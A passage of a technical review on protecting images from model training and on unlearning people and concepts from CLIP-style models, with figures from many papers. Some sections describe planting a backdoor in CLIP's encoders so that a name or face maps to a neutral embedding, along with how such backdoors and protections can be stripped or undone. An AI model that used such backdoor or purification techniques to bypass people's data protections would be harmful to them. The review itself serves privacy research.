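None of those four results involves captions. The closest evidence comes from SimCLR, a contrastive method that compares images only with other images. Jiang and colleagues tested SimCLR on CIFAR-10 images with protection designed for contrastive training. A linear probe on the encoder scored 44.9%, and purification raised this to 86.6%, compared with 90.4% for unprotected images. Purification can therefore work with contrastive training, but the experiment had no text encoder or text trigger.

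Liu and colleagues tested MEM with different encoders, trigger wordings and starting weights, but not against strong augmentation, adversarial training or purification. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) lists MEM's robustness as "Not Disclosed". *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rates both MEM and T2UE as "Non-Adaptive". T2UE creates protected data from text descriptions so that the owner needn't hand over private images. The high recovery rates for classifiers are a good reason to doubt MEM and T2UE, but they don't measure how well a trainer would do against either method.

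MEM also has a weakness that protected classifier data lacks. A trainer who knows the method can delete the first few words of every caption or have another model write new captions. Because the shuffling step ties the noise to the trigger, little in the changed captions should then match the noise. RoCLIP, the backdoor defence that pairs each image with a similar caption from a pool, might also separate the noise from the trigger, though it wasn't designed to. Both the caption changes and RoCLIP would be easy to test against MEM.

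Another gap is that Liu and colleagues protected every training pair, while most pairs in a real web dataset would be unprotected. When Dang and colleagues protected 80% of CIFAR-10, ordinary training reached 83.9% accuracy. The unprotected 20% may have been enough to produce that result, so it does not prove that the network learned anything from the protected images. For a private person, the useful experiment would be to train CLIP on mostly unprotected pairs and then check whether it had linked that person's face and name.

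*The Pen is Mightier than the Pixel* (2026) suggests that larger models such as LLaVA, which answer questions about images, may be more resilient than CLIP to existing protections, and notes that few studies have examined this.

### Protection cannot change after publication

Even a method that defeated every current countermeasure would have the timing problem that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues described for altered portraits. They model it as a game in which, each round, a person publishes new photographs altered with the best available tool, and the trainer collects them. If the trainer eventually finds a way to defeat every tool used up to a certain round, they can train on the photographs from those rounds and ignore the later ones. Faces change slowly, so the old photographs stay useful for years, and a better tool can't protect photographs that have already been collected.

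Fawkes and LowKey are public tools that alter people's photographs to protect them from face recognition. In a test on photographs of 530 celebrities, an ordinary face-recognition model had an error rate of 8% for unprotected people and 55% to 77% for protected ones. After the trainer fine-tuned the model on other people's portraits, both altered and unaltered, protected people were no harder to recognise than anyone else.

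LowKey protected photographs for longer than Fawkes against a trainer who waits for newer models. It still worked against MagFace, the model that had defeated Fawkes, but it failed against a version of CLIP that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had fine-tuned on faces. Somebody could design a new tool that fools this version of CLIP with small changes to photographs, but it would protect only photographs that nobody had collected yet.

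Switching to a newer tool doesn't restore protection if some photographs still carry the old alteration. An updated Fawkes fooled one model completely when a person had used it on every photograph, but the error rate was 6% when half the photographs carried the old alteration and half the new one. A single unaltered photograph online can also greatly reduce the protection, and many people already have one. The alterations may also attract attention, since a detector found altered portraits with 99.8% precision and recall.

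Fawkes and LowKey mislead a trained face-recognition model rather than plant a shortcut for a model learning from scratch, so these error rates don't carry over to MEM, but the timing argument does. Error-minimising noise appeared in 2021, and Zhang and colleagues list a paper from the same year that weakened it with greyscale and augmentation. Trainers who collected images with that noise can still use both methods on their copies, whatever protection the owners use today.

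### How defenders have replied

Data owners can prepare for adversarial training by simulating it while they create the noise, so that the shortcut survives. In tests by Dang and colleagues, this robust error-minimising noise limited adversarial training to 48.2% accuracy, compared with 88.6% for the original noise. It was much less effective against methods it was not designed for. Jiang and colleagues restored accuracy to 92.8% with greyscale and 92.2% with purification.

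Li and colleagues designed their method, BAIT, to overcome pretrained weights. It creates one pattern *δ* for each category and solves

$$
\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x^{i}+\delta^{j}),\,j\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta\in\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x^{i}+\delta^{i}),\,i\big)
$$

where *xⁱ* is an image from category *i*, and *j* is a different category. The condition on the right describes the trainer, whose pretrained network learns to call a dog with the dog pattern a dog. The owner, on the left, adjusts the ship pattern until the same network calls a dog with the ship pattern a ship. A pattern that can override the visible content in this way should also dominate what the network learns. BAIT starts with wrong categories that the network already finds plausible and moves on to ones that look nothing like the image.

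With BAIT, the pretrained ResNet-18 reached 14.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The original method still allowed 59.8% when given a pretrained surrogate, so most of the gain comes from the deliberate mismatch. BAIT's protection also held under moderate JPEG compression, but at the lowest quality tested, accuracy rose to 68.1%, close to the 74% for unprotected images under the same compression. Li and colleagues consider this acceptable because such strong compression visibly damages the pictures, but a trainer who cared only about accuracy might well accept the damage.

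BAIT relies on category labels to decide which pattern goes with which wrong answer, and captions don't provide them. *To See is Not to Learn* (2026), which cites the work on pretraining, addresses the unauthorised fine-tuning of large vision-language models, a setting closer to CLIP's. *DiffUE* (2026) addresses relearning more generally. It creates the protected images with a diffusion autoencoder and reports higher robustness than existing methods against the best current relearning attacks. This is useful progress, but those attacks existed before the method appeared, and the timing argument concerns later ones.

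A proof could in principle cover future trainers as well. *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (2025) takes this approach for image classifiers. Zhang and colleagues say it studies how learnable the data remain when a trainer recovers the model's parameters or when those parameters are uncertain. They class it as white-box, meaning that the owner works with the target model itself. Such a guarantee holds only for trainers that meet its assumptions. To answer the timing argument, it would have to cover purification methods and networks that don't exist yet, and for CLIP it would also have to cover changes to the captions.

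Owners could also try to keep the method secret. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest that a tool might use secret randomness for each user, so that a trainer who learned to undo one person's alterations could not undo another's. They call designing such a tool an open problem and say it would still fail against a trainer who waits. *BridgePure* (2024) shows why a public protection service is risky even if its code is private. A trainer who obtains a few images both with and without the protection can train a purifier on these pairs. *BridgePure* recommends that services check whether users own the images they submit.

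Zhang and colleagues propose measuring the extra examples, computing or queries needed to learn from protected data, as well as whether learning is possible at all. By that measure, even a breakable method may be worth using. In tests by Dang and colleagues, adversarial training took about seven times as long as ordinary training, and a company collecting hundreds of millions of pairs may not want to train for that much longer to learn from the few that are protected. Someone who wants one particular person's photographs has far fewer images to process.

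## Removing a class, a name or a face from CLIP

People whose photographs CLIP was trained on can still ask the model's owner to remove what it learned from them. In one way this is easier than removing a backdoor, because the owner knows exactly which association to remove. But the association is true, and it overlaps with abilities the model should keep, such as recognising faces and reading names.

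Suppose a private person, Anna Berg, has captioned holiday photographs in CLIP's training data. She may want to cut three links. The name-to-face link lets someone type her name and get her pictures. The face-to-name link lets someone give the model a picture of her and a list of names, and have it rank hers first. The face-to-face link lets someone with one picture of her find others using only the image encoder.

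The first two links depend on the same number, the cosine between her photograph and her name, but one can break without the other. Suppose this cosine is 0.30, the next-closest name to her photograph scores 0.22, and the next-closest photograph to her name scores 0.18. If unlearning lowers the 0.30 to 0.20, her name no longer ranks first for her photograph, so the model would pass a classification test of unlearning. Her photograph still ranks first for her name, so a search for "Anna Berg" would still find her.

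### Pulling images and captions apart

The most direct approach is to train the model until the forgotten images and captions no longer match. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *CLIPErase*, train both encoders with three losses at once:

$$
\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}+\frac{3}{N_f}\sum_{i\in F}u_i\cdot v_i+\frac{3}{N_r}\sum_{i\in R}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_i^{O}\,\|\,p_i\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(q_i^{O}\,\|\,q_i\big)\Big]
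$$

*F* is the forget set and *R* the retain set, with *N* pairs each. The first loss is CLIP's usual contrastive loss on the retain set. The second is the average cosine similarity between the image and caption embeddings of the forgotten pairs, which training pushes down. The third keeps the embeddings of retained images and captions close to the original model's. It turns each embedding into a probability distribution (*p* for images, *q* for captions, with *O* marking the original model) and measures the difference between the two models' distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are identical.

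On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, CLIPErase reduced accuracy on the forgotten classes from 86.1% to 0%. Accuracy on the other classes rose from 72.9% to 91%, but this is little evidence of what else the model kept, because the training used CIFAR-100 images and made CLIP better at classifying them. Gradient difference, an older method that raises the loss on the data to be forgotten and lowers it on the data to be kept, gave almost the same result (0% and 90%). On Conceptual 12M, a collection of web images with captions, CLIPErase's accuracy on the data to be forgotten was 0.74% in the paper's table but 0.3% in its text.

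The retrieval test is more useful for Anna because it covers both directions. Yang and colleagues removed one concept from Flickr30K, about 1% of the pairs, and measured how often a correct match appeared among the top ten results.

| Model | Caption to image, forgotten | Caption to image, retained | Image to caption, forgotten | Image to caption, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 66.7% | 60.7% | 68.3% | 59.2% |
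| Gradient difference | 7.8% | 47.1% | 7.3% | 47.2% |
| CLIPErase | 10.6% | 50.4% | 8.8% | 46.5% |

CLIPErase weakened the targeted associations from image to caption and from caption to image, but performance on everything else fell by ten to thirteen points. The paper describes this result as surpassing prior methods, yet gradient difference erased more in both directions and preserved slightly more of the model's other image-to-caption matching.

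In an ablation on CIFAR-100, adding the third loss, which keeps the model close to the original, raised accuracy on the retained classes from 73.1% to 90.8%. The original model scored 72.9%, so staying close to it shouldn't by itself lift accuracy 18 points above that, and the paper doesn't explain the gain.

CLIPErase also works on systems that reuse CLIP's text encoder. When Yang and colleagues ran the image generator Stable Diffusion with the altered encoder on captions that mentioned apples, an object detector found an apple in 2% of the pictures, down from 100%. For bicycles, chairs and elephants, the rate fell from 84–90% to 6–8%. Their main experiments don't include an attacker who tries to restore the concept.

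#### How far the similarity should fall

CLIPErase pushes the cosine similarity of forgotten image-caption pairs towards zero or below, which is probably too low. A model that never trained on the caption "Anna Berg on a beach" should still match it fairly well to the photograph, because both include a beach.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment Calibration*, measured how far the cosine similarity between an image and its caption should fall when the pair is removed. They trained CLIP on COCO, used several methods to remove a random tenth of the image-caption pairs, and compared the results with a model retrained without those pairs. The figures are average cosines, multiplied by 100.

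| Model | Retained pairs | Forgotten pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 62.1 | 62.1 |
| Retrained reference | 62.5 | 49.8 |
| Gradient ascent on the forgotten pairs | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Gradient ascent, plus training on retained pairs | 58.6 | 49.2 |
| Alignment calibration | 60.8 | 51.2 |

In the retrained model, the forgotten pairs lost only a fifth of their similarity. Alignment calibration had the smallest gap to the retrained model when averaged over the table's two columns, although the method in the row above it came closer on the forgotten pairs alone. The comparison with a retrained CLIP is this experiment's best feature. But the forgotten pairs were random, so the experiment doesn't test whether a method can make CLIP forget Anna, who appears in many photographs.

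The method minimises

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}+\varepsilon\Big[\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\,s\,u_i\cdot v_i+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\log\mathbb{E}_{k}\exp(s\,u_i\cdot v_k)-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{i\neq j}\,s\,u_i\cdot v_j\Big]
$$

where *i* and *j* run over the forget set, *k* runs over all the training data, and *ε* is the size of the forget set divided by that of the retain set. The *β* term lowers the similarity of matching pairs, as in CLIPErase. The *γ* term is the half of the contrastive loss that spreads embeddings out, and keeping it protects accuracy. The *α* term pulls each forgotten image towards the captions of the other forgotten images.

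The *α* term is there partly because data owners want to see that the removal had an effect. Wang and colleagues retrained an image-only model without 4,500 CIFAR-10 pictures, so the removal was exact. The similarity between two distorted copies of a removed picture fell by 0.025 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.081. Someone with eight photographs in the data could easily see no fall at all and conclude that the company had ignored the request. Alignment calibration makes the change visible in a grid of similarities between the owner's items.

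But a visible change is weak evidence of removal, because the retrained model shows less of it than the approximate method does, and a company that wanted to fake compliance could train for the grid alone. The *α* term did, however, also bring image-only models closer to the retrained reference, reducing the average gap over five measures from 1.25 to 0.92 points. Wang and colleagues also ran membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a picture was in the training data, but only on image-only models. They tested CLIP by similarity and did not try to restore a forgotten pair.

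#### The hyperbolic variant

Pujol Vidal, Nasrollahi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning in Hyperbolic vs. Euclidean Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, used alignment calibration to remove whole concepts, starting with dogs. They compared CLIP with MERU, a similar model whose embeddings lie in hyperbolic space, where room grows exponentially with distance from the centre. In MERU, each caption has a cone that should contain the images it describes. Their version of alignment calibration for MERU replaces cosine similarity with hyperbolic distance, pushes forgotten images towards the edge of their captions' cones, and draws forgotten embeddings towards the centre.

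On CIFAR-10, accuracy on dogs fell from 66.4% to 21.2% in CLIP and from 94.6% to 0% in MERU. MERU's stronger forgetting also reduced its accuracy on cats, which both models should have kept. On a dataset of pet breeds, accuracy on cats fell from 72% to 66.3% in MERU but stayed at about 75% in CLIP.

The CLIP model that recognised 21% of the dogs in CIFAR-10 still recognised 83.1% of those in STL-10, whose pictures are sharper. MERU recognised 38% of the STL-10 dogs. A model can therefore score low on one set of pictures while keeping the concept nearly intact, and this caveat applies to all the zero-shot results in this section.

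The paper also concludes that MERU, the hyperbolic variant, is better than CLIP at removing several concepts at once. On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, its figures for removing two concepts are identical to those for removing four, for both models, which looks like a copying error. The pet dataset still supports the conclusion. After the removal of dogs, cats, food and plants, CLIP identified 64% of the animals and MERU 28.7%. All these results come from a single random seed.

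### SLUG: one gradient and one layer

The methods so far adjust a great many weights over thousands of training steps. Cai, Tan and Asif (2025), in *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient*, change one layer, once. Their method, SLUG, computes the gradients of two losses: a forget loss *L*<sub>f</sub>, which is 1 minus the average cosine of the forgotten pairs, and the ordinary contrastive loss *L*<sub>r</sub> on a retain set. Each layer *l*, with weights *θ*ₗ, then gets two scores:

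$$
\text{importance}(l)=\frac{\lVert\nabla_{l}L_f\rVert}{\lVert\theta_l\rVert},\qquad \text{alignment}(l)=\cos\big(\nabla_{l}L_f,\nabla_{l}L_r\big)
$$

A good layer has high importance, so that a small relative change strongly affects the forgotten pairs, and low alignment, so that the change hardly affects the rest. Suppose layer A has importance 0.9 and alignment 0.6, layer B has 0.7 and 0.1, and layer C has 0.5 and 0.3. Layer C is ruled out because B has both higher importance and lower alignment. Layer A has higher importance than B but also higher alignment, so both remain, and SLUG chooses between such layers.

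The update is a straight line through weight space:

$$
\theta_l^{*}=\theta_l+\lambda\,\nabla_{l}L_f
$$

(The paper prints a minus sign, which with a positive *λ* would bring the pairs closer together.) A ten-step binary search finds the value of *λ* at which the model stops recognising the person in a small validation sample while remaining accurate otherwise.

Cai and colleagues removed celebrities from CLIP using 1,000 to 6,000 captioned pictures of each. Before the removal, CLIP ranked the right name first for 73.1% of test pictures and in the top five for 92.2%. Afterwards, both figures were zero. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 60.1% to 60%, while accuracy on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, fell from 61.4% to 58.3%.

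The choice of layer was essential. Choosing the layer by importance alone also brought recognition to zero, but it reduced ImageNet accuracy to 21%. Changing every layer along the same gradient did no better than changing one, and it reduced CelebA accuracy further, to 53.7%.

The same edit works in the question-answering model LLaVA because it uses CLIP's image encoder. Averaged over ten celebrities, the share of images in which LLaVA named the person correctly fell from 99.5% to 2.8%. Its scores also fell by one to three points on two general benchmarks and by about an eighth on a third, which tests perception. With the edited text encoder, Stable Diffusion produced pictures of electronic circuits when asked for Elon Musk.

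Objects were harder to remove. On UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark for image generators, SLUG removed the target object 75.4% of the time and preserved other objects 77.5% of the time. SalUn, which updates selected weights throughout the model, reached 86.9% and 96.4% but took 667 seconds, compared with 39 for SLUG.

SLUG is the only method here whose own evaluation includes attempts to get around it. Cai and colleagues report that in Stable Diffusion it withstood prompts that combine concepts to reach the forgotten one, and that it survived storing the weights at lower precision. They also say that it isn't robust to white-box attacks and that they can't claim complete erasure.

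Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) found SLUG less precise in *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, where they applied it to Qwen2.5-VL, another model that answers questions about pictures. The model stopped naming the three forgotten people, but its recognition of seven people it should have kept fell from 81% to 21%. It still answered correctly about 89% of the time when asked whether a picture showed a particular forgotten person. Retraining on 1% of the forget set undid most of the forgetting. The architecture differs from CLIP's, so the figures don't carry over directly, but Anna would care about a failure like the one on yes-or-no questions.

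### Redirecting a name and a face

An owner can also leave the link alone and change where the inputs lead. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors*, plant a backdoor for this purpose. Anna's name is the trigger, and the target is a neutral word such as "human". They start with a copy of the encoder and minimise

$$
-\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}\cos\big(M(x),\tilde M(x)\big)-\frac{\alpha}{|Z|}\sum_{x\in Z}\cos\big(\Delta,\tilde M(x)\big)+\beta\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta\rVert
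$$

where *M* is the original encoder with weights *θ*, the tilde marks the copy, *T* contains ordinary inputs, and *Z* contains inputs with the name or face. The first term keeps ordinary embeddings where they were. The second moves the sensitive ones to the neutral embedding Δ, and the third keeps the weights close to the original.

For the text encoder, the method replaces a random word in a caption with the name, and Δ is the embedding of the same caption with "human" instead of the name. For the image encoder, it pastes the person's face into unrelated photographs, and Δ is the average embedding of many people's faces. The text version needs only the name, and the image version needs about 30 pictures. Neither needs CLIP's training data, and the fine-tuning takes minutes.

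Hintersdorf and colleagues test privacy with an identity inference attack. The tester has photographs of a person and a list of candidate names, and writes each name into several caption templates, such as "a photo of" followed by the name. CLIP picks a name for every photograph under every template. If it picks the right name more often than any other under at least one template, the tester concludes that the person's data was in the training set. They erased only people for whom this attack had worked, so its success rate started at 100%.

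The attack never succeeded when up to 64 names were redirected in the text encoder, and ImageNet accuracy fell by about 0.05 percentage points. Redirecting faces in the image encoder was less effective. The attack failed when one or two people had been redirected but succeeded more often as the number grew, and redirecting 64 people reduced accuracy by 4.7 points. Hintersdorf and colleagues suggest that this is because a face varies with angle, light and age while a name is always spelled the same, and because face embeddings lie close together. When they changed both encoders, the attack failed for every number of people they tried.

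#### Why a redirected name is not a deleted one

Redirecting the text "Anna Berg" removes one way to query the model for her. Her photographs still produce the same embeddings as before, and a nickname, maiden name or misspelling may still match them. Hintersdorf and colleagues acknowledge this gap, giving "Terminator" and "Arnold Schwarzenegger" as an example, and expect that also redirecting the face would close it.

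If the owner changes only the text encoder, the image embeddings stay the same and the old text encoder still works with them. Anyone who kept a copy of it can compare its embedding of Anna's name with the image embeddings. For a public model such as OpenCLIP, that includes anyone who downloaded the model before the change.

The redirection can also reveal who asked for it. Hintersdorf and colleagues reject the simpler approach of filtering names out of users' queries, because the list of names would have to be distributed with the model and is itself private information. A redirected model still contains a weaker form of that list. The names can't be read from the weights, but anyone can embed "Anna Berg" and see that the result is almost the same as for "human", which would probably not be true of an ordinary unknown name.

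Finally, methods for removing backdoors already exist. Someone who wants to restore Anna's name already knows the trigger, so subtracting the backdoor's direction from the weights might remove this backdoor, as it did ordinary ones. The identity inference attack doesn't test whether it would, because the tester uses the same procedure before and after the defence.

### Forgetting part of a class

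A method that removes Anna's face by damaging CLIP's recognition of all faces is of little use. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem with animals in *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models*. They removed marmosets from CLIP while trying to keep other monkeys, even though both sets of training pictures were labelled only "monkey".

Their method has three stages. It first picks layers that matter much more for the marmosets than for the other monkeys, and trains those layers to lower the match between marmoset pictures and the label. It then trains on the other monkeys, slightly altering the pictures so that the network's internal statistics resemble those of CLIP's original training data. Finally, it averages the new weights *θ*<sup>f</sup> with the original ones:

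$$
\theta=\alpha\,\theta^{f}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta^{\text{orig}}
$$

*α* is the value that gives the best accuracy on a small calibration set. This last stage shows the trade-off clearly, because it recovers lost abilities by moving back towards a model that still recognises marmosets.

With a ResNet-50, accuracy fell from 51% to 0% on marmosets and from 54.7% to 50.2% on other monkeys. In the examples shown, searches for "monkey" and "marmoset" no longer retrieved marmoset pictures. But accuracy also fell from 68.9% to 45.2% on ObjectNet, a set of everyday objects in unusual positions.

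In another test, Zhang and colleagues made CLIP forget the airplanes in CIFAR-10. Accuracy on them fell from 81.3% to 7.6%, while accuracy on ImageNet's airplanes fell only from 53.6% to 49.8%. They count the small drop on ImageNet as precision, because they wanted the model to forget only the CIFAR-10 pictures. The same result would be a failure if the aim were to remove a person, since a model that forgot Anna's studio portraits might still recognise her in snapshots.

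#### Separating the target from the rest of the picture

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ICED*, try to forget one thing in a picture and keep everything else in it. A multimodal language model first lists the concepts that appear in the forgotten pictures. The method, also called ICED, then expresses each picture's embedding *z* as a mixture of those concepts:

$$
w^{*}=\arg\min_{w\geq 0}\;\lVert Cw-z\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1
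$$

The columns of *C* are the text embeddings of the concepts, and *w* holds their weights, which can't be negative. The last term keeps most of the weights at zero. Image and text embeddings tend to occupy separate regions in CLIP, so ICED first subtracts the average image embedding from the image embeddings and the average text embedding from the text embeddings. A photograph of Anna on a beach might be decomposed into 0.5 "Anna Berg", 0.3 "beach" and 0.2 "sunglasses".

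ICED then trains the image encoder with three losses. The first separates the target concept from the rest of the picture. (The printed formula uses the mixture of all the concepts in the picture, not just the target, so either the formula or the description is wrong.) The second pulls the picture's embedding towards a mixture without the target, in this case "beach" and "sunglasses". The third is the contrastive loss on retained data.

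With the first loss alone, accuracy on CIFAR-10's airplane class fell from 54.1% to 0%, but accuracy on the other classes also fell, from 66.6% to 40.5%. With all three losses, accuracy was 1.2% on airplanes and 74.6% on the other classes. Giving the third loss more weight further improved accuracy on the other classes but gradually restored accuracy on airplanes.

A comparison on box turtles shows the same trade-off between methods. CLIP-LIP, the third method in the table, removes a class using synthetic pictures. The average score combines seven results.

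| Method, ResNet-50 | Box turtles | Other turtles | All of ImageNet | ObjectNet | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 68.0% | 48.7% | 51.9% | 25.8% | – |
| Subgroup forgetting | 0.0% | 44.7% | 47.3% | 17.0% | 91.0 |
| CLIP-LIP | 37.0% | 52.8% | 53.8% | 25.8% | 92.0 |
| ICED | 1.2% | 50.7% | 50.4% | 20.9% | 94.6 |

ICED forgets almost as much as subgroup forgetting and retains more of the model's other knowledge. The average score is a poor guide, though, because only one of its seven parts measures forgetting. An unmodified model would score zero on that part and 100 on the other six, for an average of 85.7. This is why CLIP-LIP, which still recognised more than a third of the box turtles, scores higher than a method that recognised none. In the earlier paper by Zhang and colleagues, their own method scored 85.9 on box turtles with a ResNet-50, almost the same as an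 unmodified model would.

Both papers evaluate their methods by zero-shot accuracy and retrieval. Neither paper's main experiments include an attacker who tries to make the model recognize turtles again.

### The link from face to face

Most of these methods target the match between pictures and words. The table applies them to Anna Berg's case. The entries for the first two links extend results on objects and celebrities to her. Those for the third are inferred mainly from how each method works, because none of the papers measured whether one picture of a forgotten person still retrieves another.

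| Method | Name to face | Face to name | Face to face |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPErase | Weakened | Weakened | Not targeted |
| Alignment calibration | Weakened | Weakened | Not targeted |
| SLUG | Weakened | Cut in tests on celebrities | Unchanged if the layer is in the text encoder |
| Backdoor in the text encoder | Cut for the exact name | Cut for the exact name | Unchanged |
| Backdoor in the image encoder | Probably cut | Cut for one or two people | Possibly strengthened |
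| Subgroup forgetting | Cut for similar pictures | Cut for similar pictures | Not targeted |
| ICED | Probably cut | Probably cut | Possibly weakened |

The plots by Pujol Vidal and colleagues support the "not targeted" entry for alignment calibration. After they removed dogs, the dog pictures still formed their own group in both CLIP and MERU, although in MERU the dog captions had moved towards the cat captions. If Anna's case is similar, her name would move away while her photographs stayed grouped together.

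Redirecting her face could even make her easier to find. If the backdoor works, the model maps all her pictures to nearly the same embedding, that of the average face, and few strangers' pictures will be that close to it. Someone with one photograph of her could then find the rest by searching for near-identical embeddings. If 64 people were redirected, her pictures would at least be mixed with those of 63 others.

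ICED has the most promising design for this link because it pulls each picture towards whatever else is in it. A picture of Anna on a beach would move towards other beaches, and one of her in an office towards other offices. A plain portrait contains much less to move towards, and concepts such as "woman" or "brown hair" would remain in every picture of her. The published tests involve turtles, monkeys and airplanes, so we can only guess how ICED would handle a face.

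Face recognition researchers treat this link as a separate problem, since their models compare faces without any names. *Damnatio Memoriae* (2026), for example, is about selectively forgetting identities in the embedding space of such models. Cutting the link in CLIP would mean scattering Anna's photographs among those of strangers without making the strangers harder to tell apart. Hintersdorf and colleagues had difficulty with 64 faces, which suggests that this will be hard.

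## What embeddings retain after erasure, and how erased concepts return

Suppose an unlearning method moves Anna Berg's photographs away from her name but leaves them close to one another. A search for her name no longer finds them, but someone with a few labelled photographs of her could train a small classifier on the image embeddings and find the rest without the text encoder. Researchers test for this with a linear probe. They freeze the image encoder, compute the embedding *h*(*x*) of each labelled image, and train only a matrix *W* and an offset *b* so that the largest entry of *Wh*(*x*) + *b* marks the correct class.

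Zero-shot classification also applies a linear classifier to the image embedding, but its weights are the caption embeddings, which stay fixed. A probe can use any direction in the embedding, including directions that no caption uses. For example, suppose an embedding has three numbers and the zero-shot classifier uses only the first two. After unlearning, airplanes and ships might both have 0.6 and 0.2 as those two numbers, so the classifier can't tell them apart. If the third number is 0.5 for airplanes and 0 for ships, a probe will separate them perfectly. Yong and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that a model can match the retrained reference's outputs exactly and still differ from it in a way that a linear classifier detects.

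### Why a probe score needs a retrained reference

A high probe score alone doesn't show that a model has kept anything from the forgotten data. A network trained on birds, ships and trucks responds to wings, sky and metal surfaces, and a probe trained on labeled airplane images may be able to pick out airplanes from those features even if the network's training data contained no airplanes.

Yong and colleagues removed one class, airplanes, from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They then trained a probe on all ten classes, with the airplanes correctly labelled. After Amnesiac, one of the unlearning methods they tested, the network's own accuracy on airplanes was 0%, but the probe recognised 74.7% of them. The probe recognised 98.2% with the original network and 45.1% with a network retrained without airplanes, so its accuracy after Amnesiac was only about 30 points higher than with the retrained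 network.

The size of the excess depends on details of the test. The probe trained for only ten passes at a low learning rate, and longer training might have raised the retrained network's score more than the others. The published table gives only one score for the retrained reference, with no range across training runs. The networks also started from weights trained on CIFAR-100, which has no airplanes but does have buses, trains and rockets, so the reference already had some useful features.

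Yong and colleagues also measured centered kernel alignment (CKA) with the retrained networks and tried to restore the class by fine-tuning on five airplane pictures. They counted the class as restored when accuracy on new airplane pictures reached 90%.

| Network | Probe accuracy on airplanes | Excess over retrained | CKA with retrained networks | Passes needed to restore the class | Accuracy on other classes afterwards |
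|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 45.1% | – | 0.80 | 44–48 (7 of 10 networks) | 36–58% |
| SCRUB | 46.0% | 0.9 points | 0.52 | 4–5 (3 of 3 runs) | 0% |
| SSD | 70.2% | 25.1 points | 0.60 | 25–35 (3 of 3 runs) | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 70.2% | 25.1 points | 0.63 | 15–16 (2 of 3 runs) | 77–78% |
| Amnesiac | 74.7% | 29.5 points | 0.09 | not restored (0 of 3 runs) | – |
| POUR-P | 83.4% | 38.2 points | 0.63 | not reported | – |

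Which method forgets best depends on which of the three measures is used. SCRUB matches the retrained reference almost exactly on the probe but not on CKA. Amnesiac scores well above the reference on the probe, yet five pictures were not enough to bring the class back.

The two measures disagree partly because CKA on the forgotten images describes how airplanes are arranged relative to other airplanes, while a probe score depends only on how well airplanes as a group can be separated from everything else. A network that maps airplanes to a tight cluster in an unusual place could have a very low CKA and a high probe score. POUR-P, which projects the final embedding to remove the class, has the highest probe score of the unlearned networks, perhaps because the remaining directions still separate the airplanes.

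SCRUB regained the erased class quickly, but its accuracy on the other classes was poor. A network that called every picture an airplane would score 100% on airplanes and 0% on everything else, so SCRUB's fast return is not evidence of a stored memory. SSD and POUR-D provide stronger evidence because they regained the class in fewer passes than any retrained network and kept most of their accuracy on the other classes. For these two, the excess on the probe came with faster relearning.

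Yong and colleagues used several retrained networks for their CKA comparison, which also shows how much the reference itself varies. Pairs of retrained networks had a CKA of about 0.78 to 0.84 on the airplanes, and every unlearning method fell below that range. They point out that a value within the range would not prove forgetting, because it would mean only that CKA had found no difference.

Their measure of direction is harder to interpret. They compared the shift in the average airplane embedding from the original network to each unlearned one with the shift produced by retraining. The cosine between the two shifts was 0.70 to 0.93 for the unlearning methods and 0.96 for another retrained network. But both shifts start from the same original network, so any two methods that weaken its response to airplanes will agree to some extent.

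### Measuring the gap

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?*, build the retrained reference into their score:

$$
\Delta_{\text{LPR}}=\text{LPR}(\Theta^{u})-\text{LPR}(\Theta^{r})
$$

Linear probe recovery (LPR) is the accuracy of a probe that decides only whether an image belongs to the forgotten class. Θᵘ is the unlearned model and Θʳ is the retrained one. The experiments concern vertical federated learning, in which several organisations each hold part of every record and send embeddings to another organisation that holds the labels. Because other parties receive the embeddings directly in this setting, hiding the forgotten class in the final output offers little protection.

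On CIFAR-10, the retrained model had an LPR of 82.8%, so an unlearned model could exceed it by at most 17.2 points. With the ten-way probe of Yong and colleagues, the excess could be as large as 54.9 points. Amnesiac's excess was 3.9 points with the first probe and 29.5 with the second, and the difference in probes could explain much of that gap. The unlearned models also differed. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, Amnesiac had 13.5% accuracy on the forgotten class and its accuracy on the other classes fell to 70.1%. In those by Yong and colleagues, the figures were 0% and 97.9%.

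The largest gap for a method that passed the output test came from chest X-rays, with COVID-19 among the categories. After boundary unlearning, which shifts the classifier's decision boundaries, accuracy on the forgotten class was 0%, but the LPR was 94.7%, compared with 79.2% for the retrained model. Near the top of the scale, such a gap in percentage points understates the difference. If the forgotten and retained images formed two round clouds of equal size and spread, with centres *D* standard deviations apart, the best linear classifier would be right with probability

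$$
\Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{2}\right)
$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 79.2% corresponds to a distance of 1.6 standard deviations and 94.7% to 3.2, so the forgotten class stood about twice as far from the rest as retraining would have left it. Real embeddings aren't round clouds, but a direct measurement agrees fairly well. Yu and colleagues divided the squared distance between the centres by the total spread and got 0.031 for the retrained model and 0.115 for the unlearned one. That is a factor of 3.7, and doubling the distance would give 4.

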